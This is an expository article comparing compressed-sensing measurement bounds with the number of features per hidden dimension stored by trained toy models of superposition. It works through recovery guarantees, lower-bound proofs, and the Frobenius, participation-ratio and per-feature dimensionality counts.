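# How many features fit in a hidden dimension: compressed-sensing bounds and trained toy networks

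## The two numbers being compared

Compressed sensing studies how to reconstruct a long vector from a small number of measurements when most of the vector's entries are zero. A version of this problem later came up in the study of trained neural networks, where many researchers think that hidden layers hold more features, or separate properties of the input, than they have dimensions. The two numbers compared here describe how far this kind of compression can go. The first is the number of measurements that guarantees reconstruction in compressed sensing, and the second is the number of features per dimension found in experiments on very small trained networks.

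### Sparse vectors and linear measurements

A vector with n entries is k-sparse when at most k of them are nonzero. A linear measurement multiplies each entry by a fixed coefficient and adds up the products. Taking m measurements of a vector x means multiplying it by a matrix W with m rows and n columns, which gives m readings, h = Wx. An observer knows h and W, but not which entries of x are nonzero or how large they are. *Near Optimal Signal Recovery From Random Projections* (Candes and Tao, 2004) describes a signal made of a few spikes whose positions and heights are unknown. The observer has only a random selection of the signal's Fourier coefficients, each of which is a weighted sum over the whole signal. In Donoho's *Compressed Sensing*, the vector is a digital image. For certain classes of images with N pixels, the number of measurements needed grows only as the fourth root of N, apart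 from logarithmic factors.

If x could be anything, fewer than n measurements would never be enough, because infinitely many vectors share the same readings. Sparsity removes most of these candidates. Take three entries and two measurements:

h₁ = x₁ + x₃
h₂ = x₂ + x₃

If only one entry is nonzero, readings of (5, 0) mean that x₁ = 5, readings of (0, 5) mean that x₂ = 5, and readings of (5, 5) mean that x₃ = 5. The two measurements therefore recover every 1-sparse vector of length three. They can't recover every vector with two nonzero entries, because (5, 5, 0) and (0, 0, 5) both give the readings (5, 5), and no procedure can tell which vector produced them.

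Compressed sensing studies how small m can be, for a given n and k, without such collisions, and how to find x in reasonable time when there are none. Trying every set of k positions takes far too long when n is large. Candes and Tao instead pick the vector with the smallest sum of absolute values among those that agree with the readings. For the readings (5, 5), the candidates are (5 − t, 5 − t, t) for any number t. The sum 2|5 − t| + |t| is smallest at t = 5, which gives the 1-sparse answer (0, 0, 5). *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, 2026) restates the classical result that, with a suitable W, this method recovers every k-sparse vector exactly once m is on the order of k log(n/k).

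### The toy network

In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) asked whether training alone would produce this sort of compression in a neural network. Because nobody has a list of the true features of a real network, they generated artificial inputs in which each entry of x is a feature by construction. They assumed that any given feature is rarely present, that there are many more features than neurons, and that some features matter more than others.

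Each entry xᵢ is zero with probability S, the sparsity, and is otherwise drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. A feature is therefore nonzero with probability p = 1 − S, its firing probability. The number of active features, k, varies randomly here from input to input around its mean, pn. Guo, Liu and Gore (2026), in *Emergent phases of superposition*, use n = 10,000 features with 50 active on average in several of their experiments, so p = 0.005 and most inputs have between 36 and 64 active features.

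The network has two steps:

h = Wx
x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

The matrix W compresses the n features into m hidden dimensions, with m smaller than n. Its transpose Wᵀ maps the m numbers back to n, the bias bᵢ shifts output i up or down, and the ReLU function replaces any negative result with zero. Column i of W, written Wᵢ, is the direction in the hidden space that belongs to feature i. Using one matrix for both steps ("tied weights") removes any doubt about which direction that is. The bias lets the network output the average value of a feature that it has not stored, and a slightly negative bias wipes out small spurious outputs. Training adjusts W and b to minimise

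L = Σₓ Σᵢ Iᵢ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ)²

where the importance Iᵢ sets how heavily an error on feature i counts.

In this notation, each hidden dimension is one measurement, so m is the number of both. Papers in the two fields often use other letters. Donoho writes m for the length of the vector and n for the number of measurements, while Garg and colleagues write d for the number of dimensions and m for the number of features.

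Multiplying out the two steps gives the output for a single feature:

x′ᵢ = ReLU( ‖Wᵢ‖² xᵢ + Σⱼ≠ᵢ (Wᵢ · Wⱼ) xⱼ + bᵢ )

The first term carries the feature's own value. The sum is interference, the error that other active features cause in the readout of feature i because their directions overlap with its direction. Interference is zero if all the directions are perpendicular, but an m-dimensional space has at most m mutually perpendicular directions. Elhage and colleagues also trained the network without the ReLU. That linear version never stores more than m features, because each feature beyond the m-th would add more error through interference than it removes. With the ReLU and sparse enough inputs, the trained network does store more than m.

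Superposition means storing more features than there are dimensions, along overlapping directions. Any number of overlapping directions can fit in a plane, so Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, also require that a single decoder return every feature in the set with an R² of at least 1 − ε, for some small tolerance ε. R² is the share of a feature's variance that the decoder's output accounts for, so 1 is a perfect readout and 0 is no better than always guessing the average. Both conditions concern directions, not individual neurons. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in the survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, give the example of two features stored along the axes of two neurons. Rotating the two directions by 45 degrees makes each neuron respond to both features, but this is not superposition, because the directions are still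 perpendicular and rotating them back restores the original arrangement.

Researchers still analyse the same network four years after its publication, usually with one part changed. Guo and colleagues give all features equal importance and draw active values from the range 0 to 2. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) keeps the original inputs and the importance-weighted loss, and uses the trained network to test sparse autoencoders, which extract feature directions from a network's activations. Prieto and colleagues replace the synthetic inputs with records of which of 10,000 common words occur in a stretch of Wikipedia text, so that features appear together as they do in real data. *Effects of sparsity and superposition on loss in simple autoencoders* (2026) drops the bias, replaces the ReLU with an odd power, and uses inputs symmetric around zero. *Towards a mathematical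 theory of superposition* (2026) changes the task itself to recovering the set of active features without their values, and this simpler target allows proofs about when recovery works.

### Two features in one dimension

The smallest interesting case, which Shi and colleagues use as their main example, has two features and one hidden dimension, and can be worked out by hand. Each feature is either 0 or 1, and equals 1 with probability p, independently of the other. The weights W = [1, −1] store them as h = x₁ − x₂. Elhage and colleagues call this arrangement antipodal because the two features have opposite directions. With zero bias, the outputs are ReLU(h) for the first feature and ReLU(−h) for the second.

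| Input (x₁, x₂) | Probability | h | Output | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (1 − p)² | 0 | (0, 0) | 0 |
| (1, 0) | p(1 − p) | 1 | (1, 0) | 0 |
| (0, 1) | p(1 − p) | −1 | (0, 1) | 0 |
| (1, 1) | p² | 0 | (0, 0) | 2 |

When one feature fires, it causes negative interference in the other output, which the ReLU sets to zero. An error occurs only when both features fire at once and cancel. This happens with probability p² and makes both outputs wrong by 1, so the total expected error is 2p².

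The alternative is to give the whole dimension to one feature. With W = [1, 0], the network stores the first feature perfectly and returns zero for the second, which is wrong whenever the second fires, so the expected error is p. The antipodal arrangement does better whenever p is below 1/2, and its advantage grows as the features become rarer. Its error is ten times smaller at p = 0.05 (0.005 against 0.05) and fifty times smaller at p = 0.01.

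This comparison is a little unfair to the dedicated arrangement, as Shi and colleagues acknowledge, because guessing the average of the dropped feature beats returning zero. Setting the bias on the second output to p produces that guess and lowers the error from p to p(1 − p). Against this stronger baseline, the antipodal arrangement with zero bias has lower error only when p is below 1/3. With its best bias, it has lower error up to about p = 0.38. The correction hardly matters for rare features. At p = 0.05, the baseline error falls from 0.05 to 0.0475, which is still more than nine times the antipodal error.

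The ReLU is essential here. A linear decoder can only multiply h by one constant and add another. The covariance of x₁ with h is p(1 − p), and the variance of h is 2p(1 − p), so their squared correlation is 1/2 for every p, and the best linear readout explains half the variance of each feature. It estimates x₁ as p + h/2. When p = 0.05 and feature 1 fires alone, it returns 0.55 for feature 1, whose value is 1, and −0.45 for feature 2, whose value is 0. Its total error over both features is p(1 − p), the same as for storing one feature and guessing the average of the other, so a linear decoder gains nothing from storing the second feature in h. The ReLU readout reaches an R² of 1 − p/(1 − p), which is about 0.95 at p = 0.05 and approaches 1 as p falls.

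The toy network's own inputs take values between 0 and 1 when active, which makes a collision milder. If both features fire, the larger one comes back as the difference of the two and the smaller one as zero, so each output is off by the smaller value. Averaging over uniform values gives an expected error of p²/3, against p/3 − p²/4 for storing one feature and guessing the average of the other, so the antipodal arrangement now has the lower error up to p = 4/7. Tom McGrath, then at DeepMind, calculated the exact loss for this case, without a bias, in a comment published alongside the work of Elhage and colleagues. He found a solution they had not foreseen. When features fire often and both matter, the best weights can lie near 1/√2 for both features, so that h is roughly proportional to their sum and each output is close to their average. With weights of exactly 1/√2, the error is again p/3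 − p²/4, which drops below the antipodal error once p exceeds 4/7.

A compressed-sensing guarantee is much stricter for the same pair of features. The inputs (0, 0) and (1, 1) both give h = 0, so no decoder can separate them. The standard guarantee also covers entries of either sign, and with one measurement it fails even for k = 1, since (−1, 0) and (0, 1) both give h = −1. By that standard, two features need two dimensions. The toy network receives only nonnegative inputs, and a collision adds to its loss only in proportion to how often it occurs, so for small p, packing both features into one dimension gives the lowest loss.

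At larger sizes, the example splits into two questions. The first is how many dimensions a layer needs to guarantee that some decoder can recover every k-sparse input. The second is how many features per dimension a network learns to store at a given firing probability. A classical recovery guarantee requires exact recovery of every k-sparse input, including the hardest combination of k active features. The training loss averages squared error over random inputs, so a trained network can count as storing a feature that it sometimes reconstructs incorrectly.

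## The k log(n/k) bound and what it assumes

### Why a random matrix is enough

The standard construction fills the m × n matrix W with independent Gaussian random numbers of mean zero and variance 1/m. On average, such a matrix leaves the squared length of any one vector unchanged. Recovery needs this to hold, at least roughly, for every sparse vector at once. Candes, Romberg and Tao (2005), in *Stable Signal Recovery from Incomplete and Inaccurate Measurements*, measure how close a matrix comes to this with the restricted isometry constant δₖ, which is the smallest number for which

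(1 − δₖ) ‖x‖² ≤ ‖Wx‖² ≤ (1 + δₖ) ‖x‖²

holds for every k-sparse vector x. If δₖ is small, any k columns of W behave almost like perpendicular unit vectors, even though all n columns cannot be perpendicular to each other in m dimensions.

This property ensures that W gives different readings for any two distinct k-sparse vectors when δ₂ₖ is below 1. Their difference has at most 2k nonzero entries, so W cannot map it to zero.

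The logarithm comes from the number of possible sets of active positions. For one fixed vector, the chance that a Gaussian matrix distorts its length by more than a given fraction falls exponentially as m grows. But W must work for all (n choose k) sets of active positions, and there are at least (n/k)ᵏ of them. The failure probability summed over all these sets is small once m exceeds a constant times k log(n/k). *The Gelfand widths of ℓ_p-balls for 0&lt;p≤1* (Foucart, Pajor and colleagues, 2010) gives a version in which a Gaussian matrix with m ≥ C₁ k ln(en/k) has a restricted isometry constant below any chosen δ with probability above 1 − e^(−C₂m), where C₁ and C₂ depend only on δ.

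The decoder, from Candes and Tao, minimises the sum of absolute values, or ℓ1 norm. Foucart and colleagues prove that ℓ1 minimisation recovers every k-sparse vector if and only if, in every nonzero vector that W maps to zero, the k largest entries hold less than half of the ℓ1 norm. In the example with readings x₁ + x₃ and x₂ + x₃, W maps only multiples of (1, 1, −1) to zero. Each entry holds a third of the norm, so 1-sparse recovery works, but 2-sparse recovery fails because two entries hold two thirds. A restricted isometry constant δ₂ₖ < √2 − 1 is small enough to guarantee the condition.

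Candes and colleagues also show that this recovery is stable. Suppose the readings contain an unknown error of length at most ε, and the decoder picks the vector with the smallest ℓ1 norm among those that match the readings to within ε. Its output is then within a constant times ε of the true k-sparse vector, with a constant of about 8.8 when δ₄ₖ = 1/5. Even a decoder that already knew which k entries were active, and only had to fit their values, would make an error of about ε. When x is only approximately sparse, the bound gains a second term, proportional to the ℓ1 norm of the entries outside the k largest, divided by √k. In the same period, Donoho proved a version of the stability result for Gaussian matrices, without numerical constants.

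### Why a stable decoder cannot use fewer

Candes and Tao had already argued that, for the signals they studied, no other set of measurements could generally give higher accuracy. Donoho offered a proof of a related lower bound, but Foucart and colleagues found a gap in it and supplied a complete proof by a different route. Do Ba, Indyk and colleagues (2011), in *Lower Bounds for Sparse Recovery*, settled the question for a wide class of methods, including randomised ones. They consider decoders whose output x̂ satisfies

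‖x − x̂‖₁ ≤ C · min ‖x − x′‖₁

for every input x, where the minimum runs over all k-sparse vectors x′ and C is a constant. The minimum equals the sum of the absolute values outside the k largest entries. If x is exactly k-sparse, the right side is zero and the decoder has to be exact. If x has a small tail of other nonzero entries, the error can be at most C times the size of that tail. The proof depends on these slightly impure inputs, and it has four steps.

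1. Find many sparse vectors that are far apart. Divide the n positions into k blocks of n/k positions, and consider vectors of zeros and ones with exactly one 1 in each block. Each of these is a word of k letters from an alphabet of n/k letters. A classical result on error-correcting codes, the Gilbert–Varshamov bound, supplies a large set Y of such words in which any two differ in at least half their letters. Their ℓ1 distance is then at least k. The logarithm of the size of Y is at least about (k/2) log(n/4k).

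2. Surround each one with a ball. Around each y in Y, take all points within ℓ1 distance γk, where γ = 1/(3 + 2C). These points are sparse vectors with small tails. Because every y has ℓ1 norm k, all the balls lie inside one large ball of radius (1 + γ)k around zero.

3. Show that the measurements keep the balls apart. Suppose that y + z and ȳ + z̄, from two different balls, gave the same readings. The decoder would return the same output w for both. Since y is a k-sparse approximation to y + z with error at most γk, w would be within Cγk of y + z and so within (1 + C)γk of y. The same holds for ȳ. The distance between y and ȳ would then be at most (2 + 2C)k/(3 + 2C), which is less than k and contradicts step 1.

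4. Compare volumes. The matrix W turns every ball into a shape in m dimensions, and these shapes differ only in position and scale. The volume of each is proportional to the m-th power of the ball's radius. Since |Y| separate small shapes fit inside the large one, |Y| γᵐ ≤ (1 + γ)ᵐ, and so |Y| ≤ (4 + 2C)ᵐ.

Taking logarithms gives

m ≥ log|Y| / log(4 + 2C) ≈ (k/2) log(n/4k) / log(4 + 2C).

This has the same form as the upper bound, so no stable method can improve on k log(n/k) by more than a constant factor. But the constant is small. For n = 10,000 features with k = 50 active, Y has at least 2¹⁴¹ members, and with C = 2 the inequality requires only 48 measurements. Exact recovery of every 50-sparse vector requires 100, for a simpler reason given below. With C = 2, the packing bound exceeds 2k only when n/k is above about 16,000, so at the sizes of most toy experiments the proof shows how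 the required number of measurements grows but doesn't give a useful minimum.

The lower bound also depends on the constant C. Price and Woodruff (2011), in *(1 + ε)-approximate Sparse Recovery*, write the known bound as k log₁₊C(n/k), where the logarithm has base 1 + C. If the decoder may magnify the tail by a factor as large as n/k, the logarithm is about 1 and the bound falls to the order of k.

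The bound also assumes that the measurements are linear. As Do Ba and colleagues point out, a program with access to x itself could store the k largest entries and their positions, which takes only 2k numbers. The toy network cannot do this because its first step is linear.

So far, one matrix has had to work for every input. A weaker requirement is that, for each x, the decoder succeeds with probability 3/4 over a random draw of W. The packing argument does not carry over directly, because a tail drawn uniformly from an ℓ1 ball usually has a tiny Euclidean length, and Do Ba and colleagues show that a number of measurements proportional to k can then identify y. They prove the lower bound with communication complexity, which studies how many bits people must exchange to compute something together. Alice has a string of d bits, and Bob has to name one of them, given all the bits that come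 after it. If Alice may send only one message, it must contain on the order of d bits. Alice can encode her string as about log n members of Y, add them up with rapidly growing weights, and send the measurements of the sum. Bob subtracts the members he already has and runs the decoder to find the next one. The m measurements take about log n bits each, and together they must contain on the order of k log(n/k) · log n bits, so m is again at least of order k log(n/k). *Communication Complexity (for Algorithm Designers)* (Roughgarden, 2015) gives a fuller account of this reduction.

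### Counting bits

A simpler argument counts possibilities. Suppose that the input contains exactly k ones and that every other entry is zero, so the decoder only has to find the positions. There are (n choose k) such inputs, and each needs its own readings. If each of the m hidden dimensions carries b bits, the layer has 2^(bm) distinguishable states, and so

m ≥ log₂(n choose k) / b.

For n = 10,000 and k = 50, log₂(n choose k) is about 450 bits. A layer therefore needs at least about 450 dimensions if each carries one bit, 57 at 8 bits, 29 at 16 bits and 15 at 32 bits. These numbers cover only the positions of the active features, and storing the features' values would take more bits.

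The bit count always lies between k log₂(n/k) and k log₂(en/k), which are 382 and 454 here. The next table shows how the bit count changes with n and k.

| n | k | n/k | Bits for the positions | Bits per active feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 50 | 200 | 450 | 9.0 |
| 20,000 | 50 | 400 | 500 | 10.0 |
| 10,000,000 | 50 | 200,000 | 948 | 19.0 |
| 10,000 | 500 | 20 | 2,858 | 5.7 |
| 100,000 | 500 | 200 | 4,536 | 9.1 |

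Doubling the number of features adds about one bit per active feature, because each active feature has twice as many possible positions. Multiplying the number of features by a thousand roughly doubles the total. If n and k grow in proportion, the number of bits per active feature hardly changes, because the logarithm depends on the density k/n. This density is close to the firing probability p in the toy network's inputs. At fixed density, the bound on m grows in proportion to n.

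Roughgarden explains that this count does not prove the k log(n/k) bound, because it gives a minimum number of bits rather than a minimum number of readings, and one reading can hold many bits. If W contains only zeros and ones, each reading for k = 50 is a whole number from 0 to 50, which holds at most 5.7 bits, so 80 readings might be enough. If each coefficient of W has ℓ bits, a sum of k of them has about ℓ + log k bits. *Bit Precision Analysis for Compressed Sensing* (2009) gives a lower bound of order k log(n/k)/(ℓ + log k). When k is around √n, log k is comparable to log(n/k), so for small ℓ the logarithms cancel and the bound is of order k.

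If the decoder sees only whether each reading is odd or even, each reading gives one bit, so at least log₂(n choose k) readings are again necessary, or 450 in the example. Roughgarden also shows that three times as many random rows of zeros and ones, or 1,350 here, are enough. Two different inputs agree in the parity of all m readings with probability 2⁻ᵐ. With 1,350 rows this is small enough that, with high probability, no two inputs agree in every parity.

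At the other extreme, a single reading of unlimited precision is enough to recover an input of zeros and ones. With weights 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, the binary digits of the reading are the input. For 10,000 features, the reading would need 10,000 binary digits.

### Recovery from 2k measurements

When the active entries can take any real value and the readings are exact, the minimum number of measurements for recovering every k-sparse vector is 2k, a lower bound that Foucart and colleagues cite. If m is less than 2k, any 2k columns of W are linearly dependent, so some nonzero vector with at most 2k nonzero entries gives readings of zero. That vector is the difference of two k-sparse vectors, which therefore have the same readings. If m is 2k and the entries of W are generic, meaning that they avoid special coincidences, as random Gaussian numbers do with probability 1, any 2k columns are independent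 and no two k-sparse vectors have the same readings. The matrix with readings x₁ + x₃ and x₂ + x₃ is an example with k = 1 and m = 2. At n = 10,000 and k = 50, 100 measurements are therefore enough, whereas k log(n/k) is 265 with natural logarithms, before multiplying by any constant.

A decoder can reach this minimum by searching the sets of k columns for the sparsest vector that matches the readings, but the example has about 2⁴⁵⁰ such sets. According to *Non-negative Sparse Recovery at Minimal Sampling Rate* (2024), a polynomial-time way to find the sparsest solution is known only for Vandermonde matrices. In such a matrix, each feature i has its own number tᵢ, and its coefficients in successive rows are 1, tᵢ, tᵢ² and so on. If only feature i is active, the first two readings are xᵢ and xᵢtᵢ. The first reading gives the feature's value, and the ratio of the second to the first is tᵢ,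 which identifies the feature.

Prony's method extends this to k active features. *On Sparse Representation in Fourier and Local Bases* (2013) describes it for Fourier measurements, where any 2k consecutive readings are enough. Each reading is a sum of k terms that grow or rotate at fixed rates, so every reading is the same linear combination of the k readings before it. The 2k readings give k equations for its k coefficients. These coefficients define a polynomial whose roots identify the active features, and solving a linear system then gives the features' values.

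Decoding this way requires high precision. If the 10,000 numbers tᵢ are evenly spaced between 0 and 1, neighbouring features differ by 0.0001, so even with one active feature, an error of 0.00005 in the ratio can select the wrong one. *Non-negative Sparse Recovery at Minimal Sampling Rate* cites numerical evidence that Prony's method is too sensitive to noise to be usable. This is consistent with the packing argument, which shows that a decoder can succeed with on the order of k measurements only if it can magnify small disturbances enormously.

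ℓ1 minimisation needs the logarithm even when the readings are exact, so noise and finite precision are not its only sources. Foucart and colleagues prove this with a packing argument close to the one above. They also consider decoders that minimise the sum of |xᵢ|ᵃ for an exponent a between 0 and 1. These need on the order of k(1 + a log(n/k)) measurements, and Gaussian matrices achieve this. As the exponent falls towards zero, the logarithmic term shrinks and the requirement approaches a multiple of k. However, the minimisation is much harder with exponents below 1 because it can get stuck in local minima.

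The toy network's inputs are never negative, which helps a little. For non-negative vectors, *Non-negative Sparse Recovery at Minimal Sampling Rate* reports that a Vandermonde matrix with 2k + 1 rows allows recovery by a linear program, with an error at most proportional to the noise. The packing argument still applies when the tails are non-negative, so for columns of fixed size the constant of proportionality must grow with n/k.

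### Random inputs and noisy readings

When the inputs are random, even fewer measurements can be enough. *Optimal Phase Transitions in Compressed Sensing* (Wu and Verdú, 2011) studies vectors whose entries are independent, zero with probability 1 − p and otherwise drawn from a continuous distribution, as the toy network's inputs are. As n grows with m/n fixed, recovering the vector with probability approaching 1 becomes possible once m/n exceeds p. For n = 10,000 and p = 0.005, that means slightly more than 50 measurements.

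The threshold comes from the information dimension of an entry. When the entry is rounded to a grid of spacing 1/N, the entropy of the rounded value (the average number of bits needed to record it) grows in proportion to log N for large N. The information dimension is the constant of proportionality. It is 1 for a continuous variable and p for an entry that is continuous with probability p and zero otherwise. It is 0 for a variable with finitely many values, such as a feature that is only 0 or 1, which is consistent with a single measurement of unlimited precision being enough to recover such features.

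For a vector with exactly k active entries, Wu and Verdú cite the sharper result that k + 1 measurements are necessary and sufficient for recovery with probability 1. The measurements lie in the k-dimensional space spanned by the active columns. In k + 1 dimensions, any other set of k columns spans a different k-dimensional space. The two spaces overlap only in a lower-dimensional set, and randomly drawn active entries produce measurements in that set with probability zero.

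Wu and Verdú also give a formula for how much their decoder can magnify a small error in the readings. At p = 0.005, the factor is about 10¹⁶ when m/n is 0.006, 36,000 at 0.01, 200 at 0.02 and 25 at 0.045. These are upper limits from their proof, and a better decoder might have smaller ones. For small p, the terms in the formula that become very large near the threshold stay bounded only if m/n is at least of order p log(1/p), which means m must be at least of order k log(n/k). They also show that with noisy readings the squared error can stay proportional to the noise variance whenever m/n exceeds p, but this result is for a fixed density p, where log(1/p) is a constant. They find that ℓ1 minimisation needs far more measurements than the optimum when the vectors are very sparse.

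Noise limits b, the number of bits each hidden dimension can carry. If the signal in a reading has R times the variance of the Gaussian noise added to it, the reading conveys at most ½ log₂(1 + R) bits. *Lower Bounds for Compressed Sensing* (Parulekar and Parulekar, 2020), lecture notes from a course by Eric Price, uses this limit to prove the k log(n/k) bound in another way. A decoder that finds the right 50 features out of 10,000 in 90% of cases needs at least about 404 of the 450 bits. When the signal and the noise are equally strong, each reading conveys at most half a bit, so the decoder needs at least 808 readings. When the signal has 1,000 times the variance of the noise, each reading conveys up to 5 bits and the minimum falls to 82.

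Price and Woodruff use the same limit to find how many readings high accuracy requires. They require the Euclidean error to be at most 1 + ε times that of the best k-sparse approximation. In their hard case, the noise is so strong that each reading conveys only about ε bits, so m must be at least on the order of (1/ε) k log(n/k). An existing algorithm matches this bound up to a constant factor.

Wainwright (2007), in *Information-theoretic limits on sparsity recovery in the high-dimensional and noisy setting*, asks only which entries are active. In this model, W has standard Gaussian entries and each reading contains Gaussian noise of variance 1. The result depends on β, the smallest absolute value among the active entries. Provided that (m − k)β² grows without limit, a number of measurements of order

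max{ k log(n/k), log(n − k)/β² }

is enough for an optimal decoder, which fits the readings with every set of k columns and keeps the set with the smallest remaining error. No decoder can succeed with fewer than a constant times log(n/k)/β². If β² is about 1/k, the combined signal of k such entries is as strong as the noise in each reading, and the two bounds agree up to constants whenever k is much smaller than n, for example at most √n. If the active values are much larger, the lower bound drops well below the upper one, so these theorems leave open how many measurements strong features need.

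Wainwright compares this optimal decoder with the Lasso, a practical method that fits the readings by least squares while limiting the ℓ1 norm. The Lasso fails when m is below about 2k ln(n − k), which is 921 for n = 10,000 and k = 50. For very sparse inputs with β² near 1/k, this threshold is of the same order as the optimal decoder's requirement. If k is a fixed fraction of n, the optimal decoder can succeed with m proportional to n, but the Lasso needs m to grow faster than n.

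The table lists these results, with numbers for n = 10,000 and k = 50 where the constants are known. All the decoders in the table can search or solve an optimisation problem. One-pass decoders like the toy network's generally need more dimensions. Criteria that accept some wrong entries can reduce the number of dimensions needed.

| Criterion | Decoder allowed | Measurements needed |
|---|---|---|
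| Every k-sparse vector, exact readings | Any | 2k (100) |
| Every non-negative k-sparse vector, exact readings | Linear program, Vandermonde matrix | 2k + 1 (101) |
| Random k-sparse vector with continuous values, exact readings, success with probability 1 | Any | k + 1 (51) |
| Every k-sparse vector, exact readings | ℓ1 minimisation | Order k log(n/k) |
| ℓ1 error within a constant factor of the best k-sparse approximation | Any | Order k log(n/k) |
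| Euclidean error within 1 + ε of the best k-sparse approximation | Any | Order (1/ε) k log(n/k) |
| Positions of k ones, b bits per reading | Any | At least log₂(n choose k)/b (450/b) |
| Positions of active entries in Gaussian noise, β² near 1/k, k much smaller than n | Search over all sets of k columns | Order k log(n/k) |
| Positions of active entries in Gaussian noise | Lasso | About 2k ln(n − k) (921) |

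## Counting the features a trained toy network stores

Researchers choose n and m before training a toy network, but they have to examine the trained weights to find out how many of the n features it stores. They count stored features in several ways, which can give very different numbers for the same network.

### Adding up squared lengths

The simplest count uses the length of each feature's direction. When a network drops feature i, training shrinks Wᵢ towards zero. When it stores the feature with a bias near zero, ‖Wᵢ‖² has to be near 1, because the feature's own value reaches the output multiplied by ‖Wᵢ‖². Adding up the squared lengths therefore gives roughly the number of stored features. This sum is the squared Frobenius norm of W, and dividing it by m gives

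features per dimension ≈ ‖W‖²_F / m, where ‖W‖²_F = Σᵢ ‖Wᵢ‖²

Elhage and colleagues used this count in an experiment with n = 400 features and m = 30 hidden dimensions. All features had the same importance and the same firing probability, which they varied between runs. They plotted m/‖W‖²_F, the number of dimensions per feature. The curve has flat stretches at 1 and 1/2, which correspond to one and two features per dimension. At 1/2, the stored features form antipodal pairs, and this arrangement persists over a wide range of firing probabilities.

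We can estimate where the first plateau ends from the calculation for two features in one dimension. When n is much larger than m, some features are always unstored, and a dimension dedicated to one feature can store another if the two form an antipodal pair. With zero bias, this change lowers the loss when p is below 4/7 (about 0.57).

Elhage and colleagues also trained a smaller network, with m = 2 hidden dimensions, on five features of unequal importance. When the features were dense, it stored the two most important ones at right angles. At p = 0.2 it stored four features as two antipodal pairs, and at p = 0.1 it stored all five as a pentagon. These arrangements hold 1, 2 and 2.5 features per dimension.

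In the experiment with 30 dimensions, the exact value of n made little difference as long as it was much larger than m, and doubling m doubled the number of features learned. A network twice as wide can store twice as many features by repeating the narrower network's arrangement in a perpendicular set of dimensions. The copies don't interfere, so the error per stored feature stays the same. This scaling ends once the network stores all n features.

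The Frobenius count assumes that every stored direction has length 1, which is often false. A network that stores features as a pentagon uses a slightly negative bias to cut off small positive interference. The bias also lowers the correct output, and Wᵢ grows longer to compensate. In one run in *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, with 160 features, 20 dimensions and p = 0.01, the average squared length was about 1.40. The Frobenius count is then 224 features, or 11.2 per dimension, although there are only 160, or 8 per dimension.

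Guo and colleagues avoid this problem by using the participation ratio of the squared lengths:

r = (Σᵢ ‖Wᵢ‖²)² / Σᵢ ‖Wᵢ‖⁴

If q directions have equal length and the rest are zero, r is exactly q, whatever that length is. In the example with 160 features, r is close to 160 if the lengths are nearly equal, which gives the correct 8 per dimension. Guo and colleagues tracked r in networks with 10,000 features as the width increased, and found that r was larger than m at every width they tried.

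However, because the participation ratio ignores length, it can count features that the network barely stores. Suppose that n = 400, m = 30 and every feature is active on every input. The ReLU then has almost nothing to filter, and the network does best when WᵀW is a projection onto a 30-dimensional subspace. All such subspaces are equally good because the features are interchangeable. If training produces a random one, each ‖Wᵢ‖² is around 30/400, or 0.075. The Frobenius norm correctly gives one feature per dimension. The participation ratio is about 377, or 12.6 per dimension, although the network has stored 30 mixtures of features and no individual feature. This matters little for Guo and colleagues, whose inputs are very sparse.

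### The fraction of a dimension that each feature occupies

Both counts treat the network as a whole. To see how features share dimensions, Elhage and colleagues define the dimensionality of a single feature:

Dᵢ = ‖Wᵢ‖² / Σⱼ (Ŵᵢ · Wⱼ)²

Here Ŵᵢ is Wᵢ scaled to length 1, and the sum includes j = i. The numerator measures how strongly the network represents feature i, and the denominator measures how much all features together use that feature's direction. A feature whose direction is perpendicular to all others has Dᵢ = 1, and a feature with Wᵢ = 0 is assigned Dᵢ = 0. Shi and colleagues note that Dᵢ is the same as the feature capacity that Scherlis and colleagues defined in 2022 to study how networks divide their dimensions among features of different importance.

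For directions of length 1, Dᵢ is 1 divided by the sum of the squared cosines between direction i and every direction, including itself:

- In an antipodal pair, the other direction has cosine −1, so Dᵢ = 1/(1 + 1) = 1/2.
- In a triangle, the two other directions are 120 degrees away and have cosine −1/2, so Dᵢ = 1/(1 + 1/4 + 1/4) = 2/3.
- In a pentagon, two directions are 72 degrees away and two are 144 degrees away. Their cosines are 0.309 and −0.809, and the four squares add up to 1.5, so Dᵢ = 1/2.5 = 2/5.

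The dimensionalities of all features together cannot exceed m. Ivanov, Oozeer and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Superposition*, prove this with the m × m matrix F = WWᵀ, which is also the sum of WᵢWᵢᵀ over all features. In terms of F, the definition becomes

Dᵢ = ‖Wᵢ‖⁴ / (WᵢᵀFWᵢ)

Suppose that W has rank m, so that F has an inverse. The vectors F^(1/2)Wᵢ and F^(−1/2)Wᵢ have the dot product ‖Wᵢ‖². By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the square of this dot product is at most the product of their squared lengths:

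‖Wᵢ‖⁴ ≤ (WᵢᵀFWᵢ)(WᵢᵀF⁻¹Wᵢ)

Dividing by WᵢᵀFWᵢ gives Dᵢ ≤ WᵢᵀF⁻¹Wᵢ. The sum of the right-hand side over all features is the trace of F⁻¹F, which is the m × m identity matrix, so

Σᵢ Dᵢ ≤ m

If W has a lower rank, the same argument with a pseudo-inverse gives the rank of W as the limit.

If the features are independent and have equal variance, both sides of the inequality for a single feature are R² values. Dᵢ is the R² of the readout Wᵢ · h after the best rescaling and shift, and WᵢᵀF⁻¹Wᵢ is the R² of the best linear readout in any direction. The bound therefore limits the total R² of linear readouts, however sparse the features are. An antipodal pair has Dᵢ = 1/2 because a linear decoder can explain only half of each feature's variance. Dᵢ doesn't measure how well the ReLU decoder does, because that decoder is nonlinear.

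Ivanov and colleagues trained 3,200 toy networks with 1,024 features, between 16 and 512 hidden dimensions, and sparsities from 0 to 0.99. The sum of Dᵢ was close to m throughout, falling slightly short when the features were very sparse. The sum alone is therefore almost useless as a count, because it is about the same whether the network stores m features or many times more. How the network splits the m dimensions among the features is more informative.

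### Why the fractions cluster

Elhage and colleagues plotted Dᵢ for every feature in their networks with 30 dimensions and found that the values clustered at a few fractions, each corresponding to a geometric arrangement.

| Arrangement | Features | Dimensions | Dᵢ | Features per dimension |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tetrahedron | 4 | 3 | 3/4 | 1.33 |
| Triangle | 3 | 2 | 2/3 | 1.5 |
| Antipodal pair | 2 | 1 | 1/2 | 2 |
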